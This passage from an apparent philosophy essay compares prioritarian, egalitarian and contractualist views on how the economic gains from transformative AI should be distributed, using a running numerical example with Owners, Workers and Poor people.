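Adler also assumes that we can measure well-being numerically, that any two distributions are comparable, and that their ranking does not depend on what other options are available. If there are at least three people, the formula then follows from these assumptions and the other principles. Separability and continuity let us give each person's level a score and rank distributions by the sum of the scores. Anonymity lets us use the same scoring function for everyone. The strong Pareto principle requires a higher score for a higher level, and the Pigou-Dalton principle requires each extra unit of well-being to add less to the score than the one before.

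The result is the prioritarian formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* sets beside the utilitarian one:

- Utilitarian value = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ
- Prioritarian value = *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ)

Here *w*₁ is the first person's well-being, *w*₂ the second person's, and so on. The function *g* is strictly increasing, so a gain to anyone counts in favour of a distribution. It is also strictly concave (its graph rises less and less steeply), so an extra unit of well-being counts for more the less well-being the recipient has.

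### How much sharing is best

The formula does not specify *g*. The next table gives the scores when *g* is the square root or −1/*w*, with one person from each group. Higher scores are better, so −0.098 is the best in the last column.

| Distribution | Sum of *w* | Sum of √*w* | Sum of −1/*w* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 45 | 11.5 | −0.217 |
| Equal without AI | 45 | 11.6 | −0.200 |
| Heavily shared AI | 95 | 16.8 | −0.098 |
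| Unshared AI | 125 | 17.0 | −0.177 |
| Shared AI | 125 | 18.2 | −0.113 |

With the square root, Shared AI ranks first, and Heavily shared AI ranks slightly behind Unshared AI. With −1/*w*, Heavily shared AI ranks first. Everyone who accepts the formula agrees that some sharing is better than none, because Shared AI has the same total as Unshared AI but spreads it more evenly. They can disagree about whether to share more if that shrinks the total.

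Both functions belong to a family that Adler favours, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. According to Voorhoeve, the value of a distribution in this family is the sum of *w*^(1−γ), divided by 1 − γ, where γ is greater than zero and sets the degree of priority. The square root corresponds to γ = 0.5 and −1/*w* to γ = 2. At γ = 1, we use the logarithm of *w* instead. With γ = 0.5, a tiny benefit to someone at 10 counts about three times as much as the same benefit to someone at 100. With γ = 2, it counts a hundred times as much.

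Heavily shared AI overtakes Unshared AI when γ reaches about 0.55, and it overtakes Shared AI when γ reaches about 1.2. When γ is above about 2.65, even Equal without AI ranks above Unshared AI, so the society would do better to have perfect equality and no AI than to let the Owners keep everything. These thresholds apply only to the invented numbers in the example, and they depend on where we put zero on the scale. Adler puts zero at the point where a life is neither better nor worse for a person than not existing.

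Adler and Holtug (2025), in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, describe an argument that would link *g* to attitudes to risk. Suppose it is best for a person facing a gamble to be cautious about her own well-being, and a strictly concave function *h* describes how cautious she should be. If we also accept anonymity, standard expected-utility theory and the principle that a policy is better when it gives everyone better prospects, then *g* must be the same function as *h*. But Adler rejects the principle about prospects, so he cannot use this argument to determine *g*. Prioritarians also face a more general objection about risk from Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who object to giving extra weight to a person's worse possible outcomes when only her own interests are at stake.

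### Adding claims up or comparing them in pairs

The prioritarian formula is equivalent to adding up claims. The strength of a person's claim is the difference between her *g*-scores in the two distributions, so her claim is stronger the more she has at stake and the worse off she is. The distribution with the larger total of claims in its favour is more just.

Nagel instead compares individuals in pairs. He judges each option by how unacceptable it is to the person who would find it hardest to accept, and prefers the least unacceptable option. In a choice between two options, this means satisfying the strongest single claim. The Pigou-Dalton argument works with either method because it involves only two conflicting claims. With more people, the methods can favor different options.

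When strength is measured with the square root, an Owner's claim for Shared AI over Heavily shared AI has a strength of 2.89. A Worker's claim for Heavily shared AI has a strength of 0.79 and a Poor person's 0.76, for a total of 1.54. Comparing claims in pairs and adding them up therefore both favour Shared AI. But the running example has equal numbers of Owners, Workers and Poor people, unlike any real economy. With two Workers and two Poor people for every Owner, the claims for Heavily shared AI would total 3.09 per Owner and outweigh the Owner's claim. Comparing claims in pairs would still favour Shared AI, however many Workers and Poor people there were.

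Nagel considers two ways to measure urgency. The simplest is to treat any improvement for a worse-off person as more urgent than any improvement for a better-off one. This would favour Heavily shared AI, but Nagel does not find it especially plausible. He thinks it more reasonable to treat a large improvement for someone somewhat better off as more urgent than a very small one for someone worse off. The square root does this, although nothing in the lecture commits him to using it.

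The difference between the methods becomes much larger when very many people are involved. Suppose a government can spend AI revenue on a dividend that raises a billion people from 30 to 30.1, or on a treatment that raises 1,000 people from 10 to 30. With the square root, each patient's claim has a strength of 2.31 and each dividend recipient's 0.009. If we add claims up, the dividend wins easily, with a total of about 9 million against about 2,300 for the treatment. The treatment wins if we compare people in pairs, even if it would help only one patient.

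Giving more priority to the worse-off does not remove the disagreement. About 250 dividend recipients outweigh one patient if *g* is the square root, and about 600 do if *g* is −1/*w*. For any *g* we choose in advance, some number of small benefits will outweigh the benefit to one patient.

Many people find it hard to accept either method in every case. Nagel himself imagines a choice between preventing severe hardship for some very poor people and preventing less severe but still substantial hardship for a much larger group who are slightly better off. He finds it very difficult to believe that the very poor must always take priority. In *Equality and Partiality*, he calls pairwise comparison a significant element of impartial concern, but he also accepts that it is better in itself to benefit more people than fewer.

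Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a middle way. Many people would save one person from death rather than spare any number of others a very minor harm, but would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death. He explains both judgments with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. As *On Limited Aggregation* describes it, a claim is relevant only if it is sufficiently strong compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and we add up only the relevant claims.

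In the example, the dividend recipients' claims would almost certainly be too weak to be relevant, so the patients' claims would prevail. If the alternative were a programme that raised people from 15 to 25, each of those people would have a claim with a strength of 1.13, about half the strength of a patient's claim. If that is close enough to count as relevant, three such claims would outweigh one patient's.

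Philosophers still disagree about whether the principle is coherent. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends views of this kind against Patrick Tomlin's argument that they violate plausible consistency requirements. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) argues that an approach starting from each individual's point of view can sometimes support adding claims up, so respect for separate persons may not commit us to comparing claims only in pairs.

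Ignoring small claims protects the patients in this example, but it can also protect the rich. Suppose a tax would lower one Owner from 100 to 40 and raise each of a billion people from 10 to 10.1. With the square root, the Owner's claim has a strength of 3.68 and each recipient's claim has a strength of 0.016. If we add claims up, 234 recipients are enough to justify the tax. If we compare people in pairs, or ignore claims that are far weaker than the strongest one, the Owner's claim defeats all one billion of the recipients' claims.

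This result depends on the Owner losing a great deal of well-being, not just money. If very rich people would live about equally well with much less money, as in Temkin's example of the two film stars, the same tax might lower the Owner only from 100 to 99.9. His claim would then have a strength of 0.005, less than a third of each recipient's, and all three methods would favour the tax.

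## When everyone gains but inequality grows

Claims and complaints can support opposite rankings of two outcomes. Everyone is better off in Shared AI than in Equal without AI, so every claim favours Shared AI. But the complaints against the best-off add up to 130 in Shared AI, and nobody has a complaint in Equal without AI.

The comparison between No AI and Unshared AI is similar. Only the Owners have claims to benefits, and these favour Unshared AI, but complaints about inequality rise from 15 under No AI to 175 under Unshared AI.

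The conflict between Equal without AI and Shared AI remains however complaints are measured. On any measure, nobody has a complaint when people are equally well off and equally prudent, but at least one person does once some are worse off than others. Adler concludes that every version of Temkin's theory sometimes ranks a distribution as less fair even though everyone is better off in it.

### Adler's argument

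Adler takes this as a reason to reject complaints as an account of fairness. He reasons as follows:

1. A distribution is fair only if it respects the separateness of persons, which means that we can justify it to each person individually.
2. To respect a person in this way, we should attend to her interests, that is, to her well-being.
3. If everyone is better off in one distribution than in another, each person's interests favour it. We can justify it to everyone, and we can justify the other to no one.
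4. Fairness therefore favours the distribution in which everyone is better off.
5. Temkin's theory sometimes ranks the other distribution as fairer, so it misinterprets what fairness to separate persons requires.

Adler calls the conclusion in step 4 the Minimal Pareto Principle and keeps it weak. It applies only if everyone gains, so it does not cover the move from No AI to Unshared AI, for which he needs the strong version. It also assumes that everyone has been sufficiently prudent. It concerns only justice, so a change that benefits every person might still be worse overall if it were terrible for animals or gave some people far more than they deserved.

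The second step is the easiest to dispute. A Poor person might care more about living among equals than about the 3 units of well-being she gains in Shared AI. If respecting her means attending to her values as well as her interests, we may not be able to justify Shared AI to her. Adler replies that this objection will not persuade anyone who thinks justice is about well-being, and his argument is addressed only to them. He includes Temkin in this group because Temkin measures complaints by differences in well-being.

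But Temkin can measure complaints this way without accepting the second step. He writes in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that our concerns about individuals extend beyond how well they fare. On that view, showing that the Poor person gains from Shared AI does not fully justify it to her. She can still ask why she should be at 18 when the Owner is at 85.

### The levelling-down objection

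Adler's argument resembles a better-known objection to equality. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, imagines a natural disaster in which the better-off lose all their extra resources and become as badly off as everyone else. The disaster harms some people and benefits nobody. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must still say that the disaster was in one way a change for the better. They must say the same if we blinded the sighted without helping the blind. Parfit calls the appeal to such cases the Levelling Down Objection.

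The objector has to claim that there is nothing good at all about the result of levelling down, because egalitarians who also care about other things can agree that levelling down would be wrong.

The Levelling Down Objection is aimed at what Parfit calls Telic Egalitarians, who believe that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Deontic Egalitarians avoid the objection because they think we should sometimes aim for equality, but for some other moral reason, such as a duty to treat people fairly. They can hold that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of the others, but not to have the others brought down to theirs.

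This way out has a drawback, which Parfit illustrates with a world whose two halves do not know of each other. Half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and the alternative is a world with everyone at 145. Many of us may think the equal world is better, even though its average is lower. But a Deontic Egalitarian cannot say that the inequality makes the divided world worse, because nobody has produced the inequality or done anything wrong.

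If Parfit's levelling-down objection succeeds, equality has no value in itself, and there is no reason to choose Equal without AI over Shared AI. Parfit thinks the objection has "great force" but is not decisive. If Adler's argument succeeds, it follows only that Equal without AI is not fairer than Shared AI. It might still be better in some other way.

Temkin also discusses the mirror image of the Levelling Down Objection, the Raising Up Objection, which is closer to the case of AI. It holds that a situation does not become worse in any respect merely because some people's lives improve. If that is right, Unshared AI is in no respect worse than No AI.

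### Temkin's attack on the Slogan

Temkin thinks both objections get much of their force from a principle he calls the Slogan. According to the Slogan, one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. People often appeal to it by asking rhetorically how a situation could be worse if it is worse for no one.

One of Temkin's arguments against the Slogan concerns choices that determine who will exist, and another concerns desert. For the second, he describes two possible afterlives. In one, saints and sinners fare as they deserve, so the saints are better off. In the other, the saints fare just as well as in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. The second afterlife is worse for nobody, so according to the Slogan it is not worse in any respect. Temkin expects most people to find this hard to accept. If they think there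 is something bad about mass murderers faring better than saints, they already believe that justice can matter without being good for anyone, and equality might matter in the same way.

The philosopher John Broome replies that the second afterlife is worse for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for a person. Temkin doubts this if the saints never find out how the sinners are doing, or find out and are happy for them. He also considers an afterlife that contains only sinners, who all live as well as saints deserve to. If this is unjust and every injustice is bad for someone, it must be bad for the sinners, which is implausible.

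Broome answers that nothing is unjust in that case, because retributive justice concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Temkin thinks it also concerns what each person deserves. Otherwise, a world where everyone led a wretched life would be as just as one where decent people led good lives and thugs led poor ones, provided that the decent people were proportionately better off in both.

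Even if Broome were right about the saints, egalitarians could reply in the same way that inequality is always bad for those at the bottom, whatever else happens to them. A Worker would then be worse off in Unshared AI than in No AI, even though her wages, health and friendships were the same. As Temkin points out, this would not refute the Slogan, but nobody could then use it against equality.

More generally, Temkin argues that what makes a life good for the person living it is a separate question from what makes an outcome good. Someone might believe that only conscious experiences can be good or bad for a person, but still think a world with less justice or freedom is worse. Anyone who relies on the Slogan has to explain why this combination of views is mistaken.

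Some philosophers still defend the principle. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005) argues that it is plausible, that it supports the levelling-down objection, and that Temkin is wrong to think it conflicts with freedom, rights, autonomy and virtue.

The parallel with desert is also not enough for an egalitarian, because it gives us a reason to think that something can be bad without being bad for anyone, but no reason to think that inequality is bad in this way. A person could object to murderers flourishing but see nothing bad in a harmless inequality between innocent people. To persuade her, Temkin still has to rely on examples like the two sisters, in which equality seems to matter for its own sake.

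### Worse in one respect, better overall

Temkin accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world in which only some are. He does not think we should blind anyone, because "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He adds that justice, freedom and utility would also have terrible implications if we pursued any one of them alone.

Parfit divides egalitarians into two groups by how much they think equality matters. Moderates think an increase in inequality that harms no one is never worse overall, while Strong Egalitarians think it sometimes is. Parfit shows that the moderate view is not trivial, even though it never opposes gains that hurt no one. Suppose everyone is at 100. Moderates think it would be better if half rose to 200 and the rest stayed at 100. But they can also think it would be worse if half rose to 200 and the rest fell to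 70, even though the total would be much greater.

We can see the difference by scoring each distribution in the running example as its total well-being minus *c* times its total complaints against the best-off, where *c* is the weight of a unit of complaint relative to a unit of well-being.

| Distribution | Total well-being | Complaints | Score if *c* = 0.4 | Score if *c* = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
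| No AI | 45 | 15 | 39 | 30 |
| Equal without AI | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Unshared AI | 125 | 175 | 55 | −50 |
| Shared AI | 125 | 130 | 73 | −5 |
| Heavily shared AI | 95 | 25 | 85 | 70 |

When *c* is 0.4, the scores fit the moderate view. Unshared AI ranks above No AI, and Shared AI ranks above Equal without AI. Complaints still affect the ranking, because Heavily shared AI comes first despite having a smaller total than Shared AI. When *c* is 1, the scores fit the strong view, and No AI ranks above Unshared AI, where the Owners keep the whole gain. Unshared AI falls below No AI when *c* passes 0.5.

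These thresholds depend on how many people share the gain. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, considers a population in which one person gains slightly and everyone else stays at the same level. If each person has a complaint against everyone better off, the sum of complaints grows with the population. Suppose an AI founder in a world of 8 billion people gains one unit of well-being. Everyone else then has a complaint of 1, so the total is almost 8 billion. The founder's gain therefore makes the world worse overall unless a unit of complaint has less than about one eight-billionth of the weight of a unit of well-being. Gustafsson concludes that anyone who adds up complaints this way must either accept levelling down or give inequality almost no weight.

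The Gini coefficient and the average gap between people both avoid this problem, but as Gustafsson notes, they give up the simple addition of complaints that Temkin found compelling. Adding up complaints measured against the average also avoids the problem, since the founder's gain barely raises the average and the complaints add up to just under 1. But this measure violates the Pigou-Dalton principle.

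A pluralist could instead hold that equality has value only in some circumstances. Temkin mentions such a view, based on work by Shelly Kagan and Frances Kamm, without adopting it. Someone who held it might count complaints when choosing between Unshared AI and Shared AI but ignore them when greater equality would benefit nobody.

Temkin does not always side with the Moderates. In Crisp's case, where fine wine could go to the Rich or the Super-rich, Temkin says he would rather neither group got it in a world where millions of children die of preventable causes. He thinks indulging the rich would be bad in some way even if the resources could not help anyone else, and he leans towards thinking it would be worse overall. He adds that to defend equality he needs only the weaker claim that it would be worse in one respect.

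This leaning again raises the question of what we should do. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) discusses a version of the objection in which egalitarians must sometimes think we ought to level down, and argues that the usual pluralist reply is inadequate. The last column of the table shows one way the reply can fail, since the score there includes well-being as well as equality but still favours No AI over Unshared AI.

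### Is the value of equality a kind of fairness?

Adler allows that a more equal pattern might be better "from the point of view of the universe", perhaps by enough to make levelling down better overall. But this would be an impersonal value, and he holds that impersonal values fall outside justice.

Temkin also calls equality an impersonal ideal, because he thinks it has value beyond what it contributes to people's well-being. Unlike Adler, he regards that value as a matter of fairness, even when nobody could benefit from removing the inequality.

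Temkin must therefore accept that a society can become less fair while everyone in it becomes better off. Adler must accept that the rise in complaints from 15 to 175 does not make Unshared AI less just than No AI. He can still condemn Unshared AI, because Shared AI is more just than either.

Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, applies the idea of claims more widely, using it to rank outcomes morally as far as people's interests are concerned. If we can always compare how well off people are, his theory implies that no outcome is better in any respect unless it is better for someone, which is very close to the Slogan.

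He acknowledges that the theory can't take into account what people deserve, which he considers an important downside. He argues that if the strength of claims depended on desert, the rankings would become inconsistent. But without desert, the theory ranks the afterlife in which sinners do better than saints above the one in which everyone gets what they deserve, because some people gain and nobody loses. Temkin's example is therefore a real problem for the theory, even for readers who don't care about equality.

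Temkin, drawing on the philosopher Ingmar Persson, also argues that prioritarians already judge outcomes by more than how much people benefit, because they give extra weight to benefits for the worse-off. Adler can accept this, since in his theory only people's gains and losses count for or against an outcome, but equal gains can have different weights.

### Preferring to forgo the gains

Suppose a Worker would rather her society never develop transformative AI than have the Owners take the whole gain. On Temkin's view, Unshared AI is worse in one respect, and whether it is worse overall depends on how much weight complaints deserve. On Adler's view, she has no claim to No AI, while each Owner has a claim to Unshared AI. To defend her preference, she would have to argue that some impersonal value is important enough to justify denying the Owners their gain.

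Her position is harder to defend if she also prefers Equal without AI to Shared AI. She may be willing to give up the 7 units she would gain herself, but each Poor person would gain 3, and she cannot give that up on their behalf.

Critics may attribute the Worker's view to envy. Temkin replies that egalitarians can feel guilty about their own good fortune, or condemn the inequality between clan leaders and their followers in the distant past, without envying anyone. An Owner could share the Worker's view and vote against his own fortune. Some opponents of AI fortunes may be envious, but that does not settle whether the fortunes are unfair.

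The Worker might also have a claim if living in an equal society is one of her deepest commitments. According to desire-fulfilment theories of well-being, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Temkin points out that on such theories, inequality can make people worse off if they care deeply about equality. The Worker's level in Unshared AI would then be lower than 15.

But not every desire can count in this way. Temkin cites Parfit's example of someone who meets a sick stranger, hopes he recovers and then forgets about him. If the stranger recovers years later, his recovery does not seem to make the life of the person who hoped for it go better. So the Worker would have to show that equality is part of her own life and projects, and not just something she wants for the world.

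She might instead threaten to block AI so that the Owners will agree to share. In that case she really wants Shared AI, where she would be at 22, rather than No AI, and she has an ordinary claim to Shared AI.

### Wealth that makes other people worse off

Many people who object to great fortunes worry about what the rich will do with them. Parfit notes that inequality can cause conflict, damage the self-respect of the worst-off and put some people in the power of others. Someone who cares about equality only for these reasons values it as a means. Her objection is a claim to benefits, because she thinks people would be better off if wealth were less concentrated.

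So far, the running example has assumed that the Owners' wealth harms nobody. Suppose instead that the Owners use their wealth to weaken labour laws and public services, so that in Unshared AI the Workers fall to 12 and the Poor to 7. The Pareto principle no longer favours Unshared AI over No AI, because the Workers and the Poor now have claims in favour of No AI.

Whether those claims prevail depends partly on how much priority we give to the worse-off. If we measure the strength of claims with the square root, an Owner's claim to Unshared AI has a strength of 5.53, while a Worker's claim and a Poor person's claim to No AI add up to 0.93. Outweighing each Owner would therefore take six Workers and six Poor people. With −1/*w*, which gives more priority to the worse-off, one Worker and one Poor person are enough to outweigh each Owner.

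Inequality can also harm people by raising prices. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined that fans of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain each chose to pay 25 cents to see him play, which made him very rich. Nozick asked how anyone else could complain, since they still had the same shares as before. Temkin thinks the example is persuasive largely because we assume nobody else is worse off. If Chamberlain's wealth had driven up the price of housing, food and medical care, fewer people would find the outcome so obviously acceptable. If the Owners bid up the price of housing, a Worker with the same wage can afford less and has a claim against the arrangement.

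A remedy for one objection may do nothing about the other. Strict limits on political spending might protect the Workers from the Owners' influence without reducing the complaints. A transfer that made the Owners somewhat less rich but left them in control of politics would reduce the complaints but leave the Workers exposed to that influence.

Power that the Owners hold but do not use is harder to classify. Some philosophers think that certain things are good or bad for a person regardless of what she feels or wants. If being at someone else's mercy is one of those bad things, the Workers are worse off as soon as the Owners acquire the power, and they have a claim to an arrangement that would prevent this. If it is not, and the Workers do not mind being at the Owners' mercy, they have only a complaint until the Owners use the power against them.

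## Must the worse-off name an alternative?

Someone who objects to the fortunes of AI owners may be asked what she would do instead. Whether she owes an answer depends partly on whether her objection is a claim, which favours one option over another, or a complaint, which mentions no second option. Everyday talk about fairness includes both. According to Adler, people who complain are pointing out that others are better off in the actual outcome, a feature that counts against that outcome in a comparison with any alternative.

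Many people distrust protests like this. Geuss (2012), in *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*, describes a widespread view that critics have a responsibility to suggest something better, and he thinks the unease about purely negative criticism is mainly moral. There is also a more formal argument for requiring an alternative:

1. To object to a distribution is to ask someone to justify it.
2. People can justify only what they have chosen to do or allow.
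3. Every choice is between options.
4. An objection to a distribution must therefore favour some other option.

### Scanlon's reasonable rejection

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, fits this argument well. In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, Scanlon (1982) imagines people who are well informed, free from pressure and looking for rules they can all agree on. An act is wrong if it breaks any system of rules that none of them could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an almost identical definition from his 1998 book.

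Whether you can reasonably reject a principle depends on the alternatives. You can't reasonably reject one for burdening you if every alternative would burden others much more. *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* (Suikkanen 2005) compares the contractualist procedure to a game in which people give their reasons against each proposed principle, and the principle that faces the weakest objections wins.

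Scanlon describes a principle, A, that produces the highest average well-being but leaves some people, the Losers, extremely badly off. Under an alternative, E, nobody would be nearly as badly off. The Losers seem to have a reasonable objection to A, which in this report's terms is a claim to E. The strength of the objection depends on how bad their position is in absolute terms, how much better it would be under E, and what others would have to give up. A's higher average does not defeat the objection, since it might arise only because many people do very slightly better while a few do much worse.

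Suppose one principle for dividing the gains leads to Unshared AI and another leads to Shared AI. A Poor person can object to the first principle because it leaves her at only 10, while the second would give her 8 more units and still leave the Owner at 85. But if the only alternative were No AI, she would be at 10 either way. If only her own well-being counts, she could not then reasonably reject the principle behind Unshared AI, however rich it made the Owners.

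According to Suikkanen, Scanlon's theory does not let her reject the principle on the ground that it produces so much inequality. An objection must come from someone's own standpoint, as when a person objects to her own pain or to limits on her own life. The objection that a principle leads to vast inequalities of wealth does not belong to anyone in particular.

But a complaint in Temkin's sense does belong to someone. When a Poor person objects that she has far less than the Owner, she is talking about her own position. Suikkanen allows that a person can object to being held to different standards from others. If having less than others is a personal burden in itself, a contractualist could let her reject Unshared AI in favour of No AI, because the gap between her and the Owner would shrink from 90 to 10. Otherwise, her complaint has no place in contractualism. Adler notes that his own theory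 of claims differs little from Scanlon's framework when people may appeal only to their own well-being.

Otsuka (2017), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, explains why this kind of theory needs alternatives. To justify a principle to a particular person, a contractualist must know how she would have fared under other principles. Utilitarians, prioritarians and people who value equal patterns usually assess distributions anonymously, looking only at the levels and not at who is at each one. Suppose that the Owners and the Poor swapped places in Unshared AI. The complaints against the best-off would total 175 before and after, so an anonymous assessment would rank the two distributions equally. Yet each Poor person would have 90 units at stake. Otsuka thinks that both the anonymous pattern and the fate of each person matter.

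Scanlon's test requires that a less burdensome principle exist, but the person who bears the burden need not have thought of it. The agreement he imagines is informed, so it excludes false beliefs about consequences, even reasonable ones. A Poor person's ignorance of the options therefore does not weaken her case.

A worse-off person's willingness to put up with an arrangement does not show that it is fair. Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they could reasonably accept, because unusually self-sacrificing people might accept hardships they would be entitled to refuse. He also sets aside agreements people make only because their bargaining position is weak. If a worker accepts a poor settlement because the company can hold out longer, her acceptance does not show that the settlement is fair.

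### Gaps in the argument

A person can object to something without asking anyone to justify it. On Geuss's account, someone fully criticises a thing when they identify one of its features, judge the thing negatively, and give that feature as a reason for the judgment. A person who says it is bad that some children are born with painful illnesses does all of this without asking anyone for a justification.

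Even an objector who asks for a justification need not favour another option. A worker who asks why a colleague earns more may be satisfied to learn that he works nights. If she is not, whoever set the pay has to show that it was at least as good as the alternatives. That requires knowing what the alternatives were, and the worker may not know.

The argument's conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean that an alternative must exist or that the objector must be able to say what it was. The argument supports at most the first claim. Every choice is between options, so if someone chose the distribution, there was at least one other option.

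### When nobody could have prevented the inequality

Whether an egalitarian can deny even this depends on whether she accepts that people can justify only choices. Parfit's Telic Egalitarians think that inequality is in itself bad, so they can object to it even if nobody caused it or could prevent it. His Deontic Egalitarians think that inequality is unjust only if someone acted wrongly, and they object strictly to how it came about. Parfit (1995) explains in *Equality or Priority?* that, for them, there can be no injustice if nothing can be done. He cites Rawls's remark that the question of justice does not arise when a situation is unalterable.

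For example, some people are born healthier or more gifted than others, and until recently nobody could change that. Many Telic Egalitarians think this is bad in itself. A Deontic Egalitarian might agree that it would be unfair to hand out talents unequally if we could distribute them, but apart from any bad effects, she sees nothing to regret in the random shuffling of genes.

Rawls's position is less clear. He calls the natural distribution of talents neither just nor unjust, but he also says that people need not "resign themselves" to it. To Parfit, this suggests that Rawls is partly a Telic Egalitarian. Rawls may avoid the word "unjust" only because he reserves it for wrongdoing. If so, some of the disagreement about whether unavoidable inequality is unjust is about what the word means.

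Parfit's Divided World, mentioned above, separates the two views more sharply. One half of the world is at 100 and the other at 200. The inequality cannot cause envy or servility because neither half knows of the other, and nobody produced it by acting wrongly. In the 1995 version, the alternative is a world with everyone at 140. Anyone who still thinks the inequality makes the divided world worse must hold the telic view.

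She might instead prefer the equal world because the people at 100 are badly off, without caring about equality. But prioritarianism supports this preference only if it gives a good deal of priority to the worse-off. For example, if we take one person from each half and add the square roots of their levels, the divided world scores 24.1 and the equal world 23.7. In the Atkinson family, the equal world ranks higher only when γ is above about 1.2.

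The telic view also raises the question of who should be equal with whom. If inequality is bad in itself, it seems bad that Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. A Telic Egalitarian could say that inequality is bad only between groups that have some contact. Parfit finds this implausible because inequality has its usual bad effects only when groups have contact, and it would be a strange coincidence if it were also bad in itself in just those cases. If a Telic Egalitarian limits her concern to inequality within one community, Parfit suspects that she is really objecting to social injustice, which may make her a Deontic Egalitarian.

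The Divided World also shows that we can judge one state of affairs to be worse than another even though nobody was ever in a position to choose between them. A Telic Egalitarian may need to imagine an equal world to say that inequality makes things *worse*, but that world need not be an option for anyone.

Suppose that any attempt to share the gains from AI would destroy them. A Telic Egalitarian would still think it bad that the Owners are at 100 and the Poor at 10. A Deontic Egalitarian would find no injustice in leaving things as they are, but might find one in how they came about. If a government could have taken a public stake in the AI companies while they were small, and wrongly failed to do so, she can object to that failure even if nobody can now undo its results. On her view, there must have been an alternative at some point, but it may no longer be available.

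### Knowing what is wrong without knowing what is right

The worse-off might say that they can recognise an unfair distribution without knowing which distribution would be fair. Similarly, a defendant who discovers that her judge took money from the other side can call the verdict biased without knowing what the right verdict would have been.

The analogy supports them only up to a point. Bias is a flaw in how the judge reached the verdict, and the verdict may still have been correct. The defendant also has an alternative in mind, a new trial before an honest judge. A worker who objects to how a few companies and officials decided to divide the gains from AI could similarly ask for a public decision in which workers have a vote, without saying what the result should be. But if she objects to the inequality itself, a better procedure may not remove it.

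Geuss has a closer analogy, because it concerns a bad result. The medical authorities allow an unqualified surgeon to operate, and a patient dies in what should have been a routine operation. Her nephew could try to do three things:

- He can say what is wrong, which is that his aunt is dead.
- He might describe what would have had to be true, in medical terms, for her to survive.
- He might explain how the surgeon should have operated, or what exactly the authorities should have done.

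Geuss thinks the nephew can criticise the surgeon even if he can do only the first of these. People ask for the other two when they want criticism to be constructive. Still, the nephew's objection depends on contrasting what happened with a situation in which his aunt is alive. He need not know how she could have survived, but if no surgeon could have saved her, he could no longer blame this one for her death, though he could still think it terrible that she died.

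This contrast suggests a reply to the worse-off: anyone who objects to others having more must have equal division in mind. When we measure complaints against the average, the size of a worse-off person's complaint is also what she would gain from equal division. A Poor person's complaint in Unshared AI is 31.7, and she would gain 31.7 if the same total were divided equally, leaving everyone at 41.7.

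But we can measure her complaint against a distribution that isn't available. In the running example, heavy sharing reduces the total from 125 to 95, so it may be impossible to put everyone at 41.7. Nobody would have a complaint if everyone were at 41.7, but that is also true of any other equal distribution, such as everyone at 15 or at 5. So even if her objection tacitly favours equality, we can't infer from it which equal distribution she wants, or even that she would be better off in it.

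Often she does want to be better off. Parfit discusses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark about people who "have been cheated of the chances others have had". He replies that the real evil seems to be that they were cheated of chances they *could* have had, since levelling down would also give everyone equal chances. Many protests at AI fortunes may similarly sound like complaints about inequality when the speaker really wants a share. We can test this by asking whether she would still object if sharing were impossible. If she would not, she was making a claim to benefits, which does depend on an alternative.

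Equal division can also serve as a default. Parfit describes a view on which we need a moral reason to give some people more than others. If officials divide publicly owned goods unequally when they could easily have divided them equally, people may suspect favouritism. Someone with a smaller share then only has to point out that it is smaller, and the officials have to explain why.

This puts the burden of justification on the people in charge, but it applies only when someone is distributing something. Parfit imagines that we are about to hand out equal shares when a gust of wind scatters the resources unequally. Someone who believes in equality only as a default has no reason to collect them and start again, because nobody chose the unequal shares and so nobody has to justify them. A Telic Egalitarian does have a reason, and she can ask anyone who opposes redistribution to give reasons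 against it.

A government that sells permits to build computing capacity has to decide how to spend the money, so the default applies. Whether the default applies to an AI company's profits is less clear. The company's owners could say that the profits came from millions of separate sales and that nobody distributed them. Rawls says that justice depends on how institutions deal with differences in natural talent. A defender of the default could extend this to profits, since governments write the tax and company law that determines how much the owners keep.

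Even if nobody can justify the owners' fortunes, that does not show that everyone should have an equal share. Parfit points out that if an inequality is not justified, the better-off have no principled objection to redistribution. We need a further argument to show that there is a reason to redistribute, and another to show that the aim should be equality. A utilitarian could agree that the fortunes have no justification but want to divide them in whatever way produces the most well-being.

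### Four separate questions

Much of the dispute comes from treating four questions as one: whether a person has an objection, how strong it is, whether it shows that something else should be done, and who has to work out the alternatives.

A worse-off person can have a complaint about inequality whether or not there was an alternative, but she has a claim to benefits only if she would have been better off under one. Some people could not have been better off, because they would never have existed under the alternative. The worse-off person can raise either objection without knowing what the alternatives are.

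We can't say how strong a claim is without knowing which alternatives are possible and which of them is the right comparison. In Unshared AI, a Poor person's complaint against the best-off person is 90 whatever the alternative. But the strength of her claim depends on how much she has at stake, which is 15 units if the alternative is Heavily shared AI, 8 if it is Shared AI, and none if it is No AI.

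Temkin and Scanlon agree that we need a feasible alternative to show that something else should be done, and that we also have to consider other people's objections to that alternative. If every other option would make the Poor even worse off, a Poor person's complaint would still be 90, but it would be a mistake to change anything.

None of this settles who should work out the options, because a claim can depend on an alternative that the claimant cannot find.

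### A worker who cannot know what is affordable

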